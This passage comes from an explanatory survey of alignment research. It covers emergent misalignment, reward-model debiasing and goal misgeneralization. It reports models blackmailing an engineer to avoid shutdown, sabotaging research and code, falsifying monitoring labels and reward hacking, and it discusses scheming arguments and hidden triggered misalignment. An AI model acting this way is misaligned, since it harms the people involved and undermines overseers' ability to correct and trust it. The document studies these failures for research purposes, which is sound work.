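Later researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on each kind of advice by asking them 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Most of their answers were still acceptable, so the models had not simply become malicious.

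Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared this broad misalignment with a narrow version, in which a model gives bad advice on only one subject. They found the general solution more stable and efficient than the narrow one, and concluded that it is easier to reach in training. This loosely resembles the preference for simple features, because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn an exception for every other subject. The resemblance is only loose because nobody has counted the parts of either rule to check which is simpler.

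Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, investigated how far the misbehaviour spreads. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal response to each question was to its average response to the fine-tuning questions. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Questions closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

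This is good evidence that developers can partly predict the spread. But the correlation overstates how well they could predict a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the internal layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, the nearby questions were also the more open-ended ones, which leave more room for a harmful answer.

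The form of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as computer code and the insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Advice produced far more misalignment than code, with an average drop of 52.5% from advice to code. This fits the finding about distance, because the usual test questions look more like requests for advice.

They also argue against the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives a model an evil character. In four models that they simply instructed to be evil, harmfulness had almost no average correlation with distance from the fine-tuning data, though the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. The comparison shows that instructing a model to be evil and fine-tuning it on bad examples have different effects. It doesn't rule out that fine-tuning changes something like a character to a degree that depends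 on the question.

Small details of the data can also mislead researchers about how persistent the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed at first to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

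More worryingly, a repair may work only in the contexts developers test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a particular kind of context triggers it. In the sleeper-agent experiment, researchers deliberately built such a trigger into the models, but here it can result from attempts to remove bad behaviour.

### The same behaviour with a different meaning

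What a model learns from an example depends on the context as well as the behaviour. Betley's team also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* notes that neither these models nor models trained on secure code became broadly misaligned.

One way to understand this is to treat each example as evidence about whoever wrote it. A helpful programmer would hardly ever slip a security flaw into a customer's code, so the flaw suggests carelessness or malice. The same programmer would readily write flawed code for a class on security, so that code gives little reason to prefer "behave badly" to "do what the user asks". Training does not literally carry out this reasoning, but the models' behaviour was consistent with it.

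*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by Anthropic, found that models that learned reward hacking, a form of specification gaming, during reinforcement learning also became misaligned more broadly. Models that were told the hack was permitted generalized differently, even though the rewarded behaviour was the same.

To predict what a model will learn, developers need to consider both the rewarded actions and what the instructions imply about them. Permitting a hack does not make it desirable, and a model that has learned to exploit a scoring flaw when permitted may do so in other tasks where it believes it has permission.

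### Training on reasons as well as actions

Developers can also use broad generalization to their advantage. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct unethical behavior in Anthropic's own models. In fictional tests, Claude worked as an agent with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of the tests.

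The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which it had behaved well. The researchers compared this with training on conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Amounts of text below are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
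|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every example in the first training set showed Claude refusing to do almost exactly what it had the opportunity to do in the tests, but this helped only slightly. Adding explicit reasoning about ethics helped much more. Another set was less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, yet it worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with less than one twenty-eighth of the text.

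The more important difference appeared in separate automated audits of a wider range of behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment there, but the model trained on advice did better. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

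A plausible explanation is that "do not take this kind of bait" fits the test-like dilemmas as well as "act ethically" does. The advice contains no such bait, so the narrower rule would not help a model produce it. But an unfamiliar setting was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to match its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, so the quality of the responses accounted for most of the improvement.

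Kutasov and colleagues also had success with text even less like the tests. When they trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

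The results come mostly from small and medium-sized Claude models, and the researchers do not fully understand why the methods work. They also do not expect the methods to prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI systems.

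The company's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is also cautious. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice dataset is compatible with this, since it was one of many that Kutasov's team tried. The two assessments suggest that broad generalization is possible, but that developers cannot assume it and have to check for it with tests that differ from the training.

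### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers have tried to predict what models will learn by comparing how many goals of each kind would fit the training. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, the result is much more likely to be an X.

The best-known version of this argument concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme. The goals of a model that is not scheming have to be harmless in themselves, so there seem to be far fewer of them. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed it in a report on scheming.

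Whether the argument works depends on how strongly training favours each goal. Let *F* be the set of goals that fit the training, *I* the ones among them that the developers would accept, and π(*g*) the relative weight that training gives to goal *g*. Then

$$P(\text{acceptable goal})=\frac{\sum_{g\in I}\pi(g)}{\sum_{g\in F}\pi(g)}.$$

If one goal in a thousand is acceptable and training is equally likely to produce each, the probability of getting the acceptable one is 0.1%. If training favours it a thousand times as strongly as each of the others, the probability is about 50%. We can therefore infer very little from the number of goals unless we know something about how strongly training favours each one.

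In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope mainly argue that a network is not equally likely to learn every rule that fits its training data. If it were, they argue, networks would always fail on new data, because far more functions fit the training examples and go wrong elsewhere than fit them and stay right, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. Yet trained networks usually do well on new data from the same source. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has an inner goal separate from its behavior.

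Defenders of counting arguments have replied that engineers worked for years to find methods that prevent this kind of failure, so people had good reason to predict it before those methods existed. Developers may not yet have comparable methods for preventing scheming. Some defenders also argue, without assuming equal weights, only that scheming should be taken seriously because many scheming goals fit the training and nobody has shown that training avoids them. This weaker argument is more reasonable, but it doesn't support any particular probability of scheming.

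It also matters what one counts. Consider a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$$

and otherwise outputs 0. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them give a neuron that always outputs 0. Only one gives a neuron that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and at no other time, and none gives one that outputs 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Someone who counted functions would treat all of these as equally likely, but someone who picked parameters at random would get the simplest function nearly half the time. Training does not pick parameters at random either, so even this count is only a rough guide to a real network.

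A preference for simple functions explains why networks avoid most of the functions that fit the training data, but it does not show that they avoid bad goals. Simplicity can be a reason to expect scheming or to doubt it, depending on which goals are simple for the network.

In a related dispute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they offer little evidence for this and no theory that data could refute. The demand for evidence is fair, but an untested prediction may still be true.

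The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a network is equally likely to learn any rule that fits its training data. In the artificial dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, a network equally likely to use any feature would use the simple one once in 250 times, but the networks relied on it exclusively. They did so regardless of whether anyone would have wanted them to use it, so the result does not support the optimistic conclusion that training tends to find the intended goal.

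The experiments on language models also don't support a general forecast in either direction. Training on bad examples changed behaviour more broadly than Betley's team had expected, while training on thousands of good examples changed it less broadly than Anthropic had hoped. Li and colleagues could predict where misbehaviour would be worst, but only after choosing the bad examples themselves. None of these studies tested whether ordinary training produces a schemer. To argue that a particular kind of training favours the intended goal, developers need comparisons like the one between test-like dilemmas and advice. They need to use similar models and check the results in situations unlike those in training.

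## Separating quality from its correlates in learned reward models

In CoinRun, a simple program can compute the reward by checking whether the character has reached the coin. Developers of language models can't write a similar check for whether an answer to an open question is good, so they often train a separate network, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting human judgements. They then use the scores to train the language model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model has learned to prefer long or flattering answers, the language model will learn to write them.

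### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters usually see a prompt *x* with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives separate times for a soft and a hard yolk, and the reward model scores it 2. Another gives a single time and scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose the fuller answer 73% of the time.

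Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the fuller answer, this loss is 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more, in the opposite direction. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the loss, which depends only on the difference between them.

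### Why length earns reward

The loss depends on which answer the rater chose, not on why. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 700,000 comparisons used to train several strong reward models and found that the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. A reward model that could use only which answer was longer would minimize its loss by scoring the longer one 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6. Bold text, bullet points, stock openings and agreement with the user can earn reward in the same way.

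A reward model that can also judge content will still use length if its judgement of content is imperfect. Let *C* be the true value of an answer's content, with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model sees a noisy reading *M* of the content and a length *L*, each equal to *C* plus independent noise of variance 1. If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate is

$$\mathbb E[C\mid M,L]=\frac{M+L}{3}.$$

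The reward model gives length as much weight as the direct reading of content, although the raters in this example care only about content. That weight is correct for answers like those in the training data. But a language model trained on these scores can raise an answer's estimated content by 1 by adding three units of padding and no content. As with the asthma rule, the correlation fails once someone acts on the predictions.

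*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which a hidden variable affects both content and length. An ordinary reward model could be exploited by padding, but a model that first removed the part of the data explained by length gave length a weight of about zero.

### What would change if only length changed

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for each extra word. This would also lower the score of the egg answer with two cooking times, which is longer because it contains more information. The penalty can even make the bias worse. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, found that ordinary reward models trained on solutions to mathematics problems already gave longer solutions markedly lower scores.

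A causal diagram separates the two ways in which length and ratings can be connected:

$$\text{length}\longleftarrow\text{content}\longrightarrow\text{quality}\longrightarrow\text{rating},\qquad\qquad \text{length}\overset{?}{\longrightarrow}\text{rating}.$$

Adding useful content makes an answer both longer and better. The arrow with the question mark stands for any effect that length has by itself. Testing for that effect means changing the length without changing the content and seeing whether the rating changes. Adding a second cooking time does not test this because it also changes the content. Adding "That's a great question!" comes closer, although it also adds flattery.

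Knowing whether a feature causes higher ratings doesn't settle whether the reward model should reward it. Some raters may like long answers for their own sake, or enjoy being agreed with. Length or agreement then causes higher ratings, and the effect may be the same in every group of raters. Developers who meant the model to be informative and truthful would still want to remove that effect from the reward model. But if a user asks for a 500-word summary, length is part of what makes the answer good.

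### Adding answers to other prompts

Liu and colleagues tried to remove every feature that has nothing to do with the prompt, without listing such features. Their method, robust reward model training (RRM), creates new comparisons from existing ones in three steps:

1. Take a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and bring in answers that were written for other prompts.
2. Label either of the prompt's own answers as better than any of the imported ones.
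3. Label two imported answers as tied.

In the new comparisons, a long, neatly formatted answer to the wrong question ranks below a short answer to the right one and ties with a short answer to another wrong question. The researchers kept only the new comparisons on which an ordinary reward model's predictions were clearly wrong or uncertain, leaving 2.4 million training examples, including the originals.

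On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, RRM raised accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15%. A language model trained with RRM wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for one trained with the ordinary reward model. Its win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, was 52.49%, compared with 33.46% for the other model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that using answers from other prompts is effective.

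Liu and colleagues argue that the new examples eliminate the effect of prompt-independent features, but the labels alone do not guarantee this. A reward model could give every off-topic answer 0 and every on-topic answer 10 plus a bonus for length. It would agree with all the added comparisons and still reward padding. As with grue, the data also fit a rival rule. The shorter answers suggest that the trained model did not learn such a length bonus, or at least not fully.

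### Making scores independent of length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the counterfactual itself. Let *Z* be a feature that should not matter, such as length, and let *T*(*z*) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if *Z* had been *z*. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

$$r(T(z))=r(T(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

Checking this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length. Wang and colleagues consider such pairs very hard to make, for example by turning a response of length 100 into the response it would have been at length 50. They therefore sort the existing answers into groups by length and add a penalty when the distribution of scores, *P*ₘ, differs between groups:

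$$-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

The penalty enforces independence between score and length, which is a different condition from counterfactual invariance. Invariance guarantees independence only if the part of an answer unaffected by length is also statistically unrelated to it, and content is often related to length. Suppose half of the long answers to a question are complete and a fifth of the short ones are. A perfect judge scoring complete answers 1 and the rest 0 would average 0.5 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, and the penalty would treat the difference as bias.

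In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3 8B, models trained with the method still beat the starting model more often than models trained with a plain length penalty did. The method also reduced the use of an agreeing phrase that the researchers had planted in the preference data. In the prompts, users suggested an answer and said they were unsure. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer with 80% probability and otherwise at the start of the rejected one. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses to 92.67% of test prompts. The conditional penalty reduced this to 19.78%, and the unconditional one to 62.64%.

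The users' suggestions in the prompts were correct, so this result shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but not that it stops a model from endorsing false beliefs.

Removing a correlation sometimes reduced accuracy. In a test on film reviews, the researchers had tied positive opinions to particular topics, such as music. On reviews that mentioned those topics, the conditional version reduced the bias, but average accuracy fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional version raised accuracy to 88.0% and removed less of the bias.

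### Rewriting answers to change one cause of quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) specifies what should matter in an answer instead of what should not. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For the egg question, it might replace a correct cooking time with a wrong one. The reward model learns to prefer the better version of each pair.

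Crome also presents pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as tied. For a tie, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where Δ is the difference between the scores. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base model, Crome scored 87.84% on RewardBench, compared with 81.22% for an ordinary reward model and 82.54% for RRM. The gap was wider on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks answers correctly after meaning-preserving changes such as paraphrasing and added comments. Crome scored 72.71%, compared with 59.97% for the ordinary model and 64.68% for RRM. On new comparisons from the same source as the training data, Crome was about half a percentage point less accurate than the ordinary model, so developers who ran only an ordinary test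 on held-out data would have had no reason to choose it.

Crome's theory assumes that causal attributes never affect spurious ones, but they often affect length. A rewrite that adds a missing fact will usually make the answer longer, so training on the original and the rewrite also teaches the reward model that longer is better. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that other attributes may change along with the intended one, and they rely on the tied pairs to counteract this. However, the tied pairs are off-topic, so the model could still learn a bonus for length that applies only to relevant answers, as it could with RRM.

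### Methods from 2026

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, needs no list of attributes. It splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one, which the researchers call "causal". A second predictor estimates the raters' preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever information improves those estimates.

The training objective does not ensure that the "causal" part is causal. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so training favours keeping length in that part. The method also limits how much information each part can carry. This may favour broadly useful features over incidental ones, but it is an inductive bias and does not identify causes.

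CausalRM nevertheless ranked 85.6% of pairs correctly on mathematics problems from datasets not used in training, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. Its average score also varied less with solution length (standard deviation 0.03) than that of Wang and colleagues' penalty (0.09) or ODIN (0.12), an earlier method that learns separate scores for quality and length. When the researchers added a stock opening to the preferred answers, its accuracy on conversations fell by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model.

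Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reward answers for fitting the prompt. They collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer alone. The four answers share a subject but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. They then use the decoder's error as an extra signal in training the reward model.

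The decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But it distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing, so it measures relevance rather than general quality. The method raised average RewardBench accuracy from 83.09% to 85.42%, but slightly lowered safety accuracy because refusing a harmful request looks off-topic. This happened even though the researchers had switched the signal off for the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training pairs.

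Both Srivastava and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also reran RRM on the same base model, which allows a comparison with the original results.

| Study | Average, ordinary → RRM | Safety, ordinary → RRM | Reasoning, ordinary → RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 80.6% → 84.2% | 78.5% → 83.9% | 94.6% → 90.6% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 81.2% → 82.5% | 77.5% → 74.7% | 85.9% → 87.3% |
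| Lu and colleagues | 83.1% → 84.4% | 89.7% → 81.0% | 82.9% → 91.4% |

RRM improved the average in the original study and both reruns, but it helped with safety and hurt reasoning in the original and did the opposite in the reruns. The studies used different training data, and Lu and colleagues had to change how the method handled ties. Developers who care about one kind of task therefore need to test the method on their own data instead of relying on the published average.

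### When the rewrites are wrong

Methods like Crome depend on a language model changing one attribute of a text and nothing else, but this can easily fail. To measure how much a chosen attribute affects a reward model's scores, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite texts so that only that attribute changed. GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes as well.

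In one test, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. The researchers added spelling mistakes to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone who compared the two would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

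Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Writing Re for a rewrite that switches the attribute, the two estimates for this review are

$$R(y)-R(\mathrm{Re}(y))=-2.0,\qquad R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y)))-R(\mathrm{Re}(y))=0.$$

Both texts in the second comparison have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels out. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero no matter how many mistakes the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate became steadily less accurate.

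The method gave much smaller effects for length in leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to correct several biases, including length. The model had improved less on length than it first appeared, and may have started to penalise complexity. If so, its developers had trained away something useful while correcting a smaller problem than they thought.

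But the double rewrite is also hardest to justify for length. The method assumes that unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. That is plausible for spelling, but a rewriter asked to lengthen an answer is likely to add facts, and one asked to shorten it is likely to cut them, so the changes in content would not cancel out.

Nobody can reliably measure how often rewrites go wrong, because there is no correct version to compare them with. Reber and colleagues point this out, and judged quality by reading samples instead. Srivastava and colleagues offer indirect evidence. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that chose the attributes and wrote the rewrites, with the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome's score on reWordBench fell from 72.71% to 67.90%. Crome still beat RRM, but it lost more than a third of its gain over the ordinary reward model.

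The kind of error in the rewritten pairs matters as well as the number of errors. If 10% of the pairs are mislabeled at random, the best score difference for such a pair is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the reward model still scores the better answer higher. But if every improved rewrite is also longer, the reward model can learn to reward length even when all the labels are correct.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by naming the faults they want to remove, but they may miss other faults. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five specified types of bias. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness, and finds severe failures in particular categories. A test like this can reveal weaknesses that an average score hides, but only those its designers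 thought to include.

Someone also has to decide which differences should count. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the counterfactual to prompts, requiring a model's conclusions, recommendations and tone to stay the same when only demographic details change. That requirement is sensible for a question about how to write a cover letter, but the answer to a question about the right dose of a medicine may need to depend on the user's age.

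## Finding situations where the intended goal and its rivals disagree

Developers can detect a proxy goal only in situations where it leads to different behaviour from the intended goal. For example, they can find out that a reward model favours long answers only from pairs in which the longer answer is worse. They need to find situations where the two goals differ in this way before release, often without knowing what the proxy goal is.

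### Distinguishing situations and regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues develop their theory using the example of a mouse in a maze. The intended goal, *R*, is to reach a piece of cheese. The proxy goal, *R̃*, is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. Each layout of the maze is a level, *θ*. *V*ᴿ(*π*; *θ*) is the average return that a policy *π* earns in that level under goal *R*. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

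A level is distinguishing, by a margin *C*, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return for the intended goal:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-C\quad\text{for some }\pi\text{ that maximizes }V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. The first definition requires only "some" policy because a policy that pursues the proxy goal can also achieve the intended one by luck. For example, if two routes to the corner are equally short and only one passes the cheese, a mouse heading for the corner might come across the cheese on the way.

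Ordinary training is meant to maximize the average return over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice it stops a little short of the maximum. Let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels in the mix and *ε* the shortfall at which training stops, with all returns between 0 and 1. The first theorem is that whenever *α* ≤ *ε*, some policy has an average return within *ε* of the maximum but pursues the proxy goal in deployment.

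Suppose that the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in 1% of the training levels, and that a perfect mouse would earn 1 on every level. Suppose also that training stops once the average return is within 2% of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 on 99% of the levels and 0 on the rest, so its average of 0.99 meets the threshold. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the levels after release, its average falls to 0.10. The theorem shows only that such a policy could meet the threshold. Whether training produces it depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

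The proposed remedy uses regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy earns:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary, which is another part of the training program, picks levels where the regret is as large as possible. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 1 wherever it misses cheese that it could have reached, so the adversary keeps giving it those levels, however rare they were in the original mix. Training then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

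$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where *Λ* is any mix of levels the adversary could choose. The second theorem is that a policy within *ε* of this minimum is also within *ε* of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof is short. The mouse can see the whole level, so a perfect policy has no regret anywhere. A policy within *ε* of perfect therefore has a regret of at most *ε* on every level, and so at most *ε* on average over any mix. With *ε* at 0.02, the corner-runner cannot pass.

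An adversary that looked for low return instead of high regret would be less useful. It could choose mazes in which walls seal off the cheese. Every policy gets zero return in such a maze, so regret is zero and the mouse has nothing to learn.

### Three maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on agents in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its rivals disagree, from 0% to 100%.

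| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

In the last maze, most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, and an agent with the wrong goal kept collecting keys it could not use. When distinguishing levels were rarer than in the table, agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on the distinguishing ones. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, so developers cannot rely on any single percentage.

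The regret-based methods worked with fewer distinguishing levels. One keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner maze, both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL had the exact regret, it did so in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

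Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return. A simple algorithm can find this for a small maze, but not for most real tasks. The researchers therefore also tried estimating regret by subtracting the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. Suppose a level has three chests worth one point each, and the agent has never opened more than one of them and now always opens one. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 2, so the adversary has no incentive to choose the level.

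The adversary also has to be able to reach the distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could do this, the method prevented the failure even when none of the original training levels were distinguishing. Developers therefore don't have to know the proxy goal, but they need a simulator that can produce situations where it fails.

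The most important assumption is that the reward is still correct in those situations. This is easy to ensure in a maze because the program tracks where the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a reward is often least reliable in unusual cases. If a reward model gives too much credit for length, an adversary will search for questions that the language model answers too briefly by that standard, and training will make its answers longer. The method can make a model pursue the rewarded goal more faithfully, but developers must first express the intended goal correctly in the reward.

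### Generating the rival rules first

Developers may have no reward for a new situation but have unlabelled examples of it, such as undiagnosed X-rays from a new hospital. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which uses such examples to find several rules that fit the training data. A person then chooses among the rules.

They explain it with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One rule sorts these by animal and another by background, and both are always right. DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Every head has to label the training photographs correctly. On the unlabelled photographs, which include some cows on sand, training penalizes the heads for the mutual information between their predictions *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂, a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

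$$I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2)=\sum_{\hat y_1,\hat y_2}p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\ln\frac{p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)}{p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)}.$$

Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new photographs. If both heads use the animal, they always agree, and the mutual information between their predictions is ln 2, or about 0.69. If one uses the animal and the other uses the background, knowing one prediction doesn't help in guessing the other, and the mutual information is 0. If the method penalized agreement instead, the second head could avoid the penalty by giving the opposite of the first head's answer on every new photograph. It would still be using the same feature, and the mutual information would again be 0.69.

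A person then labels a few of the new photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most right. One photograph of a cow in the desert may be enough. For the model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for a chest tube, an X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung but no tube could serve the same purpose.

Lee and colleagues tested this on the images that pair a digit with a vehicle. They wanted the network to use the vehicle, which ordinary networks ignore. On new images with the pairs mixed up, ordinary training and two methods designed to resist spurious correlations did no better than guessing. DivDis was right more than 75% of the time, and a single label was enough to pick the better head.

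They also trained DivDis on photographs in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. DivDis scored 82.4% on the combination of bird and background it found hardest. Two separately trained networks scored 34.8% together, and 36.0% when the researchers used labels to pick the better one. Training several networks and choosing among them is therefore not enough when they all learn the same rule.

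Other results were less dramatic. On images of tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, DivDis detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best other method that used unlabelled images. On photographs of celebrities' faces, it scored only 55.0% for the hardest group. A rival method scored 81.1% when researchers tuned it with labels for each group, but 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

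The unlabelled examples have to include cases where the correlation fails. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) finds that DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method that trains its rules one after another, both usually benefit from unlabelled data in which the misleading feature matches the label less often than in training. If all the cows in the unlabelled photographs were also on grass, the penalty would not push the heads to separate the animal from the background.

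Stuart Armstrong, who used a related method to repair the CoinRun agent, calls the general task concept extrapolation. It means extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A system rewarded for "happy" images might later learn to change the text. It should then detect that expression and text no longer match, and produce a candidate goal for each.

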